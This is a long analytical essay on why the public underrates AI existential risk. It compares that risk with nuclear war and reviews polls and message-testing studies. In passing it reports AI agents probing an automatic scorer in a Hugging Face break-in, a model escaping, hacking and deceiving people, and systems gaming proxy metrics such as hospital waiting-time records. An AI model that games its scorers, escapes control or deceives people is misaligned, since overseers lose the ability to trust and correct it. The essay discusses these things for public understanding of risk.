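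But people who ranked the risks reasonably, using only evidence, might give the same poll answers as people who failed to imagine the risk from AI. Nuclear weapons exist, they work, and governments keep some of them ready to launch, whereas the argument about AI depends on systems that nobody has built yet.

Two other findings are hard to explain by availability. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, cite earlier research in which people dreaded nuclear war but thought it relatively unlikely. The availability heuristic is about how people judge likelihood, so a vivid image should have made war seem probable as well as terrible. YouGov also found that age made no difference to Americans' concern about nuclear weapons. If memories of real events drove the concern, people over 65, who lived through the Cuban missile crisis, should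 have been more worried than people under 30, who were born after the Soviet Union collapsed. Photographs and films reach every generation, which may be why personal memory matters so little.

The age gap was large for AI, with 60% of adults under 30 at least somewhat concerned that it could end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Neither group had a real AI catastrophe to remember, but both had access to decades of films about hostile robots. Those films give people something to picture, but they are a misleading guide to misspecified goals.

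### The two dangers compared

The table compares nuclear war with a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Its last column separates differences in the hazards themselves from differences in our exposure, meaning what people have so far seen, measured or tried.

| | Nuclear war | Misaligned AI | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past event | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Smaller incidents, no catastrophe | Exposure |
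| Physical image | Fireball, ruined city | Mostly film robots | Both |
| Trigger | An order to launch, perhaps after a false alarm | Possibly no single moment | Hazard |
| Responsible actor | One of nine states | Developers, users, or nobody who intended harm | Hazard |
| Measurable quantity | Warheads, explosive power | Some abilities, but goals only indirectly | Both |
| Warning | A political crisis, then minutes | Failed tests and incidents, unless a system hides its behaviour | Both |
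| Known countermeasure | Deterrence, arms control, inspections | Testing, limits on access, shutdown, all unproven against far more capable systems | Mostly exposure |

Some differences between nuclear and AI risk come from what people have seen, and others come from the risks themselves. In 1944 almost nobody could have pictured a nuclear explosion, although the physics was the same as it is today. The bomb became easy to imagine because of what people saw afterwards. The lack of a past AI catastrophe is a difference of the first kind, and a disaster would quickly remove it.

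Even after a disaster, nuclear and AI risk would still differ in what triggers the harm and who is responsible for it. A warhead does harm when somebody uses it, whereas the support system does a little damage with each ticket it closes in normal operation, and no employee could point to the moment when it went wrong. People might also learn to picture a serious accident and still miss its cause. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, is easy to remember as hacking, but it began with agents trying to find out how a scorer worked.

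Better research may partly fix the lack of measurements, and METR's time horizons are one attempt to do so. But an AI system's goals will probably remain harder to observe than a nuclear stockpile.

### Deterrence, false alarms and nuclear winter

The explosion is the simplest part of nuclear risk. Whether one happens depends largely on deterrence, the prevention of an attack by convincing the other side that the retaliation would be unbearable. Deterrence consists of what leaders believe about each other, so it can't be photographed. When it succeeds, no attack happens, but that could also be due to luck.

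If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the past 80 years, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been $0.99^{80}$, or about 45%. If the annual chance had been 0.1%, it would have been about 92%. Making the annual risk ten times smaller only about doubles the chance of 80 peaceful years, so we can learn little about the size of that risk from the fact that no war happened. We also can't count the wars that nearly happened the way governments can count warheads.

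Accidental nuclear war is just as hard to picture. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Nobody involved wanted a war, so someone looking for a villain would have missed the danger, which came from a faulty reading, a procedure and having only a few minutes to decide.

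Nuclear winter takes still more steps to explain. Burning cities would produce smoke, and the heat of the fires could lift some of it above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out and it could block sunlight for years. Temperatures would fall, harvests would fail and people would starve even in countries that were not attacked. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger. Other researchers expect less smoke to rise that high, and so expect milder effects. No one has observed a nuclear winter, so both sides rely on computer models and on evidence from volcanoes and wildfires.

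Each of these dangers is delayed, invisible or dependent on what other people believe, and would be as hard to explain to a newcomer as a proxy objective. But unlike AI risk, nuclear risk has an ending that everyone can imagine, so people can be deeply concerned about it without understanding how it might come about.

### How publics and leaders reacted

Even for Hiroshima, the public's understanding of the harm depended partly on journalists. Early Western coverage showed the cloud and the flattened city but much less of what had happened to the people there, partly because American occupation authorities censored reports from Japan. In August 1946 *The New Yorker* gave a whole issue to John Hersey's "Hiroshima", which followed six survivors through the day of the bombing and the weeks after it. The issue sold out quickly, and radio stations broadcast readings of it.

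The evidence that Hersey changed minds is mostly indirect. Readers sent letters, but people who write to magazines are not typical of the public. Stronger evidence comes from Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war in 1945. He published a long defence of the bombing a few months after Hersey's article, partly to answer growing criticism, so the government evidently believed that opinion could shift.

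Television reached far more people. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and nearby Lawrence. About 100 million people watched. Researchers surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast about things like how often they thought about nuclear war, whether they expected to survive one, and which weapons policies they supported. They generally found modest effects and little change in views on policy.

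A possible reason is that most viewers already believed nuclear war would be terrible, so they had little left to learn from the film. Its publicity had also begun weeks earlier, so the "before" surveys may have missed part of the effect. The film was aimed mainly at concern, rather than at understanding, belief or action. It showed what missiles do to a town but spent little time on why anyone would launch them.

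President Ronald Reagan saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that banned a whole class of nuclear missiles. The treaty is weak evidence of the film's influence, because Reagan had said before 1983 that nobody could win a nuclear war, and Gorbachev's arrival in power changed what was possible. In the same diary entry, Reagan also concluded that America needed a deterrent. A frightening image can lead viewers to support disarmament or rearmament, depending on what they already believe.

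The idea of nuclear winter reached the public in the same season. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published their calculations in *Science* in December 1983, after Sagan had described them in a Sunday newspaper magazine. Gorbachev said years later that such models had strongly encouraged him to act. This is his own recollection, but it is at least an example of an abstract scientific argument reaching someone with the power to use it. It helped that Turco had coined the memorable name "nuclear winter" and that Sagan explained the calculations in plain language.

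The public has largely forgotten nuclear winter. In January 2023 Paul Ingram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States. Only 3.2% of the British participants and 7.5% of the Americans said they had heard of it from recent media or culture. Slightly more, 5.4% of the British and 9% of the Americans, said they remembered it from the 1980s.

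Ingram also had participants read about an imaginary Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and say whether the West should retaliate with nuclear weapons. Support for retaliation was lower among those who had first seen graphics about nuclear winter, by 16% in the United States and 13% in Britain. Participants were responding immediately to a hypothetical scenario, so we don't know whether the effect would last. Still, a short explanation of an indirect, invisible danger seemed to change a judgement about policy, which *The Day After* had mostly failed to do.

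### Why a billion deaths may not feel worse than a million

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and used the term "psychic numbing" for how they had stopped feeling in order to cope. Slovic and others later applied the idea to people who only read about mass death. They argue that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims and may shrink as that number rises.

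In an experiment published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people five dollars for filling in a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of victims gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seems to have weakened the appeal of Rokia's story.

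People also respond to proportions. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, participants valued saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. This tendency should make extinction seem especially bad, since it kills everyone, yet many people do not treat it as a special case. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported in 2019 that most participants saw a bigger difference between peace and a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone than between that catastrophe and extinction. More participants judged the second difference to be bigger when the question drew attention to the long future that extinction would prevent.

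These findings may explain why existential risks in general arouse less concern than their scale would suggest, but not why people worry more about nuclear war than about AI, since the possible death toll is enormous in both cases. Nuclear war differs in having individual victims with names and stories, such as the six survivors in John Hersey's *Hiroshima*. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so there are no survivors to interview, and if a writer invents victims, readers can dismiss the whole scenario as fiction.

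### What the nuclear analogy lends and what it distorts

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it, and advocates have since used it in briefings for lawmakers.

The statement conveys the seriousness of AI risk through its comparison to nuclear war and its list of signatories, both of which mean something to a reader who has never thought about AI risk. It compares priorities and does not claim that AI would cause harm in the way a bomb does. But it doesn't explain how AI would cause harm, so readers may rely on what they associate with nuclear war.

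*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that some respondents thought war and pandemics much more important than AI. It warns that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, though people who object to the comparison might still support action on AI. We would need message tests to know whether such comparisons help or hurt overall.

The analogy also offers precedents. In *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024), Klyman and Piliero recall that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. One similarity they find useful is that both technologies require a physical ingredient that governments can try to control: enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and large numbers of specialised chips for an advanced AI model. Rivals can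 also share safety technology, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without a code.

Klyman and Piliero nevertheless think the differences matter more. Nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use, because a power station can run without the steps needed only for bombs. The same AI model, however, might help a chemist design a medicine or a terrorist make a poison. Moving a reactor across a border is hard to hide, while anyone can copy a model once its developer releases it. Private companies also dominate AI development. In 2023 they built 51 notable models, while governments built two.

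They therefore look to agreements that limit behaviour where controlling the technology is impractical. The American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea restricted dangerous manoeuvres and required each side to give notice of some manoeuvres, but it did not limit the ships. A similar rule could require notice of AI incidents or of large training runs. The Outer Space Treaty makes states answerable for what their companies do in space. These precedents would fit AI better than a treaty based on counting warheads.

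Most of the harms that Klyman and Piliero discuss involve a person who decides to do damage, such as a terrorist or a propagandist. Comparing AI to a weapon works fairly well for this kind of misuse but badly for misspecified goals. A weapon does what its owner wants, so the natural remedy is to keep it away from bad people. The company in the ticket story had good intentions and full control over who used its system, and neither helped. Comparing AI to a nuclear bomb also suggests that the harm would come all at once, with everything fine until then, and that a few governments could negotiate an agreement. Someone who thinks this way may wait for a clear sign of crisis that never comes, or worry only about hostile states.

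*Today's AI Threat*, another article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war, and that comparing it to a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It recommends thinking of AI as a disruption that spreads through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways.

This version corrects the idea that catastrophe must come as a single blow, and it allows for harm that builds up through many connected steps. Carlsmith's argument ends with this kind of harm, a problem that grows until people can no longer correct it. However, the article's examples are disinformation, political polarisation and fake media, which are already happening and don't require misaligned goals. A reader could accept all of them and still see no reason to expect loss of control. Nuclear winter also begins with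 a war that somebody starts, so the comparison still involves a deliberate decision, while misspecified goals can cause harm without one.

An analogy only helps if the listener knows what it refers to. Most people know what a bomb does, but Ingram's survey suggests that few would recognise nuclear winter. A speaker who used nuclear winter, the more accurate comparison, would have to explain the smoke, the lost sunlight and the failed harvests before discussing AI.

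## What happened when messages about AI risk were tested on the public

Researchers and campaigners have tried explaining AI risk to the public by arguing about goals, quoting worried experts, telling the story of one victim and talking first about jobs. Some found that people changed their minds, while others found that extinction was the subject least likely to make people act. These results are easier to reconcile if we note whether each team measured belief, concern or action.

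### Written arguments

In an early experiment in 2016, Scott Alexander asked about three thousand readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays. Four argued that AI is a serious risk, and the fifth was a placebo on an unrelated subject. According to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, average concern rose by half a point on a scale from 1 to 10, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The four AI essays did not differ significantly in their effect.

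Readers also rated separate steps of the argument. Even after reading it, they were least convinced that people would build human-level AI before 2100 and that it could become superintelligent within a year. They found it more likely that a superintelligent AI would "turn hostile", although this wording suggests a motive, and the argument about misspecified goals does not depend on one. The readers were unusual in that only about 2% had never heard of the debate. One suggested that people might have raised their ratings out of politeness to a writer they liked.

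In 2024 the research group AI Impacts tested a wider range of arguments on the American public. It surveyed about 570 people in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one, and its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the poll "small and scrappy". Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of ten arguments for this risk, or a control text, and estimated the chance again.

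In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points. Of the 500 people, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifteen.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example because AI makes events move too fast or gives people catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new agents ranked lower, including the one closest to goal misspecification, which concerns competent agents whose goals differ from ours. The argument that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, ranked last. As one commenter pointed out, participants' initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so the 5% figure may have lowered them. If so, the argument's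 low ranking is weak evidence about whether people trust experts.

Two or three different answers could also have changed an argument's rank. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each text, and of those about nine would have raised their estimates and seven lowered them. AI Impacts introduced the control text as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants still rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts, and it raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that the control text rated highly because it is a good argument that AI will make music, and the question did not ask what the argument was compelling for.

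In some rounds AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument, and the effect reversed. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If raising and lowering were equally likely, the 28 people who changed their estimate would split at least this unevenly only about once in 80 times. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives one such counterargument to the claim that a more intelligent species would dominate us: elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Someone who reads an unfamiliar argument followed by a plausible, unanswered objection has a fair reason to become less confident. A commenter suggested adding an answer below each objection, which AI Impacts had not tried.

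### An hour at Harvard

At a live event, a speaker can answer objections. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected beforehand. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience believed immediately before and after the event.

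Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. About 60% did not change their answer, and those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
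|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who had already heard a lot about the arguments had less reason to change their minds when they heard them again. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have given more weight to some of Kestin's objections, such as that language models may interpret human values better because they learn from human writing. But only two experts changed their answer, so there may be nothing to explain.

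The event had no control group, the speaker co-wrote the paper, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The estimates were also high partly because the question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Still, the change among newcomers is large, as we would expect if some people doubt AI risk because they have never heard the case for it.

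### Victims, headlines and a real break-in

Other researchers have tested stories instead of arguments. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues asked whether people respond more strongly to one victim than to statistics, as donors did when they read about Rokia. Their 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that described the scale of the problem in numbers.

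All the stories made people more concerned, and those with a single victim had a slightly larger effect. Readers also found the single-victim stories more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference. (One figure caption in the post reverses the vividness result.) The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. Unlike the others, it was set in the future, so a story can be compelling without describing a real event.

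None of the stories was about a system with the wrong goal, but Ward and colleagues do give advice on that subject. A well-known example in AI safety involves asking an AI to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells. Ward and colleagues point out that readers may struggle to see why this is dangerous, and suggest saying instead that AI systems could earn money, rent more computers and soon form a "population" of billions. This is much easier to picture, but it leaves out what the strawberry example is meant to show, which is how hard it is to give a very powerful system even a modest goal safely. A speaker who followed the advice might make the audience more concerned without helping them understand misspecified goals.

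Critics worry that stories about AI causing extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Except for a control group, who saw no headlines, each participant saw five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

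The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently change how people rated immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had seen these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. It did not appear again in the third and largest experiment, where all the groups still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

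The distraction hypothesis therefore looks wrong about individuals' beliefs, though it could still be right about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. The experiments also show that people's beliefs about catastrophe can shift without any explanation of how it would happen, since five headlines leave little room for one.

The firm Engagious looked for a message that would appeal to both sides of American politics. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they followed a script to show which lines they liked. In late July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the August sessions, details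 of the Hugging Face break-in had become public, and Engagious used the incident instead of the executives' warnings. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk now seemed plausible to both sides.

Engagious gives no sample sizes and had no control group. It had also changed other parts of the script, adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The incident may well have made the difference, but this comparison cannot prove it. It is also unclear what participants learned from the incident. Engagious describes a model that escaped, hacked others and deceived people, but does not mention the automatic scorer that the agents were trying to understand. Participants responded by naming films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so they may have come to see the danger as real while still imagining a villain.

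In the July groups, people supported six proposed policies, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A campaigner who only wants these policies may not need to change anyone's beliefs about extinction.

### Extinction against jobs

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) made extinction compete with other subjects for attention, which none of the experiments above did. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

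On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high rating. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

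According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results the theme came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The averages also depend heavily on individual messages. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. Existential risk had only three messages, and someone else might have written better ones.

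A high score does not guarantee action either. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because many thought retraining was their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues still recommend starting with jobs and children. They hope that safety tests and audits introduced to protect children could later help prevent catastrophes, but admit that such a campaign might achieve only age limits for chatbots.

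### Worried, but with other priorities

Polls from September and October 2026 found widespread concern about AI in the United States, even though the argument about machines' goals ranked low. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of people were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. This fits the AI Impacts survey, where the argument about humans misusing power moved readers more than the one about machines' goals. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

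Quinnipiac measured concern about extinction, whereas another October poll, by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, measured how many people saw a high risk of it. Only 33% did, compared with 73% who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% who saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Quinnipiac's figure, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could sensibly be very concerned about it without calling the risk high.

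Neither question measures salience, because neither asks people to rank AI against other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a survey that did. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems. Yet in various polls around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

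In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. Direct questions like these reveal little about priorities because respondents can support every goal without having to choose among them.

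The 2025 ranking is out of date, because it came before the Hugging Face break-in and before company leaders called for slower development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), data centres have become prominent in major races before the midterm elections, so AI may have moved up voters' lists. If it has, the reason could be local building projects rather than fear of extinction. The same article quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also mentioned *Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI was going.

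### Thoughts of death and personal connections

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to extinction messages, including exponential growth bias and terror management theory. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and existing view of the world. Someone who hears that everyone will die might therefore dismiss the message because it is frightening, however good the argument is.

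Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are applying results from other subjects to AI and have no direct experimental evidence for this. The explanation also depends on how well the original experiments replicate, which they do not discuss.

Their own results fit the theory only partly. The theme of weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality and mental health, though it too is a reminder of death. People in the focus groups repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots, and the children's theme came second. Online searches for "AI suicide" rose far more than searches for "AI extinction". These examples concern other people's deaths, so the theory could still hold if people find only their own death hard to face. But the headlines Hoes and Gilardi used were about risks to everyone, and they made readers more inclined to believe in a catastrophe.

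Avoidance may still affect what people choose to read, because at home they can skip an article that researchers would have shown them in an experiment. Researchers could test this by offering people a choice of headlines, some about extinction, and recording which ones they open.

The remaining explanation is that AI takeover is too remote from people's lives. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which they call the self-reference effect. People can easily relate losing a job or a child to themselves, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this is not true of an AI takeover. However, the effect concerns memory, so it doesn't by itself show that a personal message will make people act.

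Two studies on subjects other than AI risk tested whether making a distant risk personal changes what people support. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives under some future event. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the event was a 14-month wait for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 participants, it was a cyberattack on satellites. The comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

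Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.) The effect on policy views was 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller for science funding because people already had firmer opinions about it, as it had received about 30 times as much news coverage. AI also receives heavy coverage, but many people may not have settled views on loss of control, so it is hard to say which result would apply.

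*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment on climate change that used stories about the future, some of them personalised. The stories increased empathy with people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to related charities.

Personal stories can also draw attention away from the cause of a problem. Some of Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants said they had thought about their own difficulties and forgotten science funding in general. Others complained that the satellite story described the disruption but did not explain how an attack would cause it. A personal story about AI could similarly lead someone to vividly imagine losing access to their bank account without learning why a system would pursue the wrong goal.

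### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies that used messages about AI.

| Study | What people received | What they were asked for | What this measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | A long essay | Ratings of worry and of separate claims | Concern, belief |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | A probability | Belief |
| Kestin and Soares | An hour of talk and questions | A probability | Belief |
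| Ward and colleagues | One short story | A rating of worry | Concern |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | Ratings of what AI could cause | Belief |
| Engagious | A script that argued for regulation | Reactions to each part | Plausibility, support for policies |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Many short messages | The most and least compelling | Relative power to prompt action |

The Harvard event, where extinction arguments worked, is compatible with the ranking test, where they came last, although these two results appear to conflict the most sharply. Suppose a person has a 30% chance of signing a petition after reading about jobs and a 28% chance after reading about extinction. If people can reliably tell that the jobs message moves them slightly more, they will pick it every time, and the extinction message will look ineffective. Yet a campaigner who used the extinction message would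 get only two fewer signatures per hundred readers. Conversely, a talk could raise the audience's estimates by 12 points without leading anyone to sign anything.

Message length also matters. The messages in the ranking test were all about as long as the line about the therapist, which has 14 words. Fourteen words are enough to say that AI could take your job, because the listener already knows how people lose jobs and what happens next. An argument about misspecified goals needs several steps, and Soares had an hour to go through them. The ranking test shows that extinction works poorly as a short message, but it didn't measure how people respond to the full argument.

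The audiences were also very different, since people who attend an evening lecture on AI risk are more likely to be open to the subject than members of an online survey panel. This could help explain why objections had such different effects. The replies may also have mattered, because AI Impacts' readers saw objections with no reply and lowered their estimates, while the Harvard audience heard objections that Soares could answer. An easy test would be to show the same objections to two random groups and give only one of them the replies.

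### The missing measure

None of these studies measured whether people understood optimisation or proxy objectives. AI Impacts came closest by asking readers "Do you understand this argument?", but it did not discuss the answers in its write-up. Those answers would be weak evidence of understanding anyway, because a reader who mistakenly thought the argument was that machines will come to hate us could still have answered yes.

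A better test would use a new example. Researchers could give one group a short explanation of proxy objectives, based on the support desk, and another group an equally long text about AI and jobs. Both groups would then read about a hospital that trains an AI system to reduce the average waiting time recorded on its computers. People who understood the explanation should predict that the system might stop recording patients who wait a long time, even if it were polite or well-meaning. They should also notice that a rule against deleting records would leave the system other ways to lower the average.

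Participants would then estimate the risk of a catastrophe, say how worried they were and, if they wished, write to a politician. If the explanation improved their predictions and also raised their estimates, lack of understanding would be part of why people doubt AI risk. If their predictions improved but their estimates stayed the same, a better explanation of proxies would probably not persuade the remaining doubters.

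## Whether doubters have missed the idea or rejected the argument

Until someone runs a test like that, we can only guess why people doubt AI risk. A common guess is that doubters have not understood the idea because it is hard to grasp. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that for years people often dismissed warnings about AI systems as hypothetical or alarmist. They might have done so because they missed the idea, or because they understood it and thought the evidence was weak.

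### Explaining a belief away

In philosophy, a debunking argument attacks a belief through its origins. Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns that they believe this only because they took the pill no longer has a reason to believe it, even though Napoleon did lose. According to Guy Kahane, such arguments have two premises, that the belief has a certain cause and that this cause has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. Both sides of the dispute about AI can make such arguments.

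| | Aimed at doubters | Aimed at believers |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | People doubt AI risk because the ideas behind it are hard to grasp | People believe in AI risk because of vivid films, worried friends and jobs that depend on the subject |
| Link to the truth | The ideas would be just as hard to grasp if the risk were real | Films, friends and jobs would have the same influence if the risk were imaginary |
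| Conclusion | Such doubt is no evidence that AI is safe | Such belief is no evidence that AI is dangerous |

If doubters and believers are both shown to be biased, that is a reason to discount both groups' opinions, but it leaves the size of the danger as uncertain as before. Bias on one side doesn't show that the other side is right about whether AI is dangerous.

The first premise is also hard to establish on either side. Psychologists have shown that people misjudge exponential growth, but not that this makes them doubt AI risk. Nor has anyone shown that films or friends account for most of the belief in AI risk. Professional interest could push people either way, since a company may want regulators to think its product is safe and investors to think it is immensely powerful.

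In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) uses the argument against believers. He blames the panic over the July attack on people's willingness to believe the AI industry's stories about how powerful its agents are. He may be right about why people panicked, but finding out what the agents did required reading their records, as investigators from METR and Redwood Research later did.

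It still matters whether a particular doubter has understood the argument. Suppose 60% of people can't follow it and would doubt it whether or not the danger were real. The other 40% follow it and reason fairly well, so 30% of them would doubt it if the danger were real and 70% if it were not. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real should lower that estimate to 45% after meeting a random doubter, and to 30% if that doubter followed the argument. The figures are invented, but they show why informed doubters deserve more attention than a count of all doubters.

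### Field's survey of experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find out how much they know about AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on a fellowship in Cambridge. About one in ten replied, giving 111 respondents. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

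They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that become more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
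| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which programs learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Training a model to make the smallest average error on its examples | 43% |
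| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many variables depend on one another | 41% |

According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, and a larger share had heard of it.

People can also understand the idea without knowing the term. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Some of them must have reached that view without knowing the term. Field asked people to rate their own familiarity with the concepts but did not test whether they could use them.

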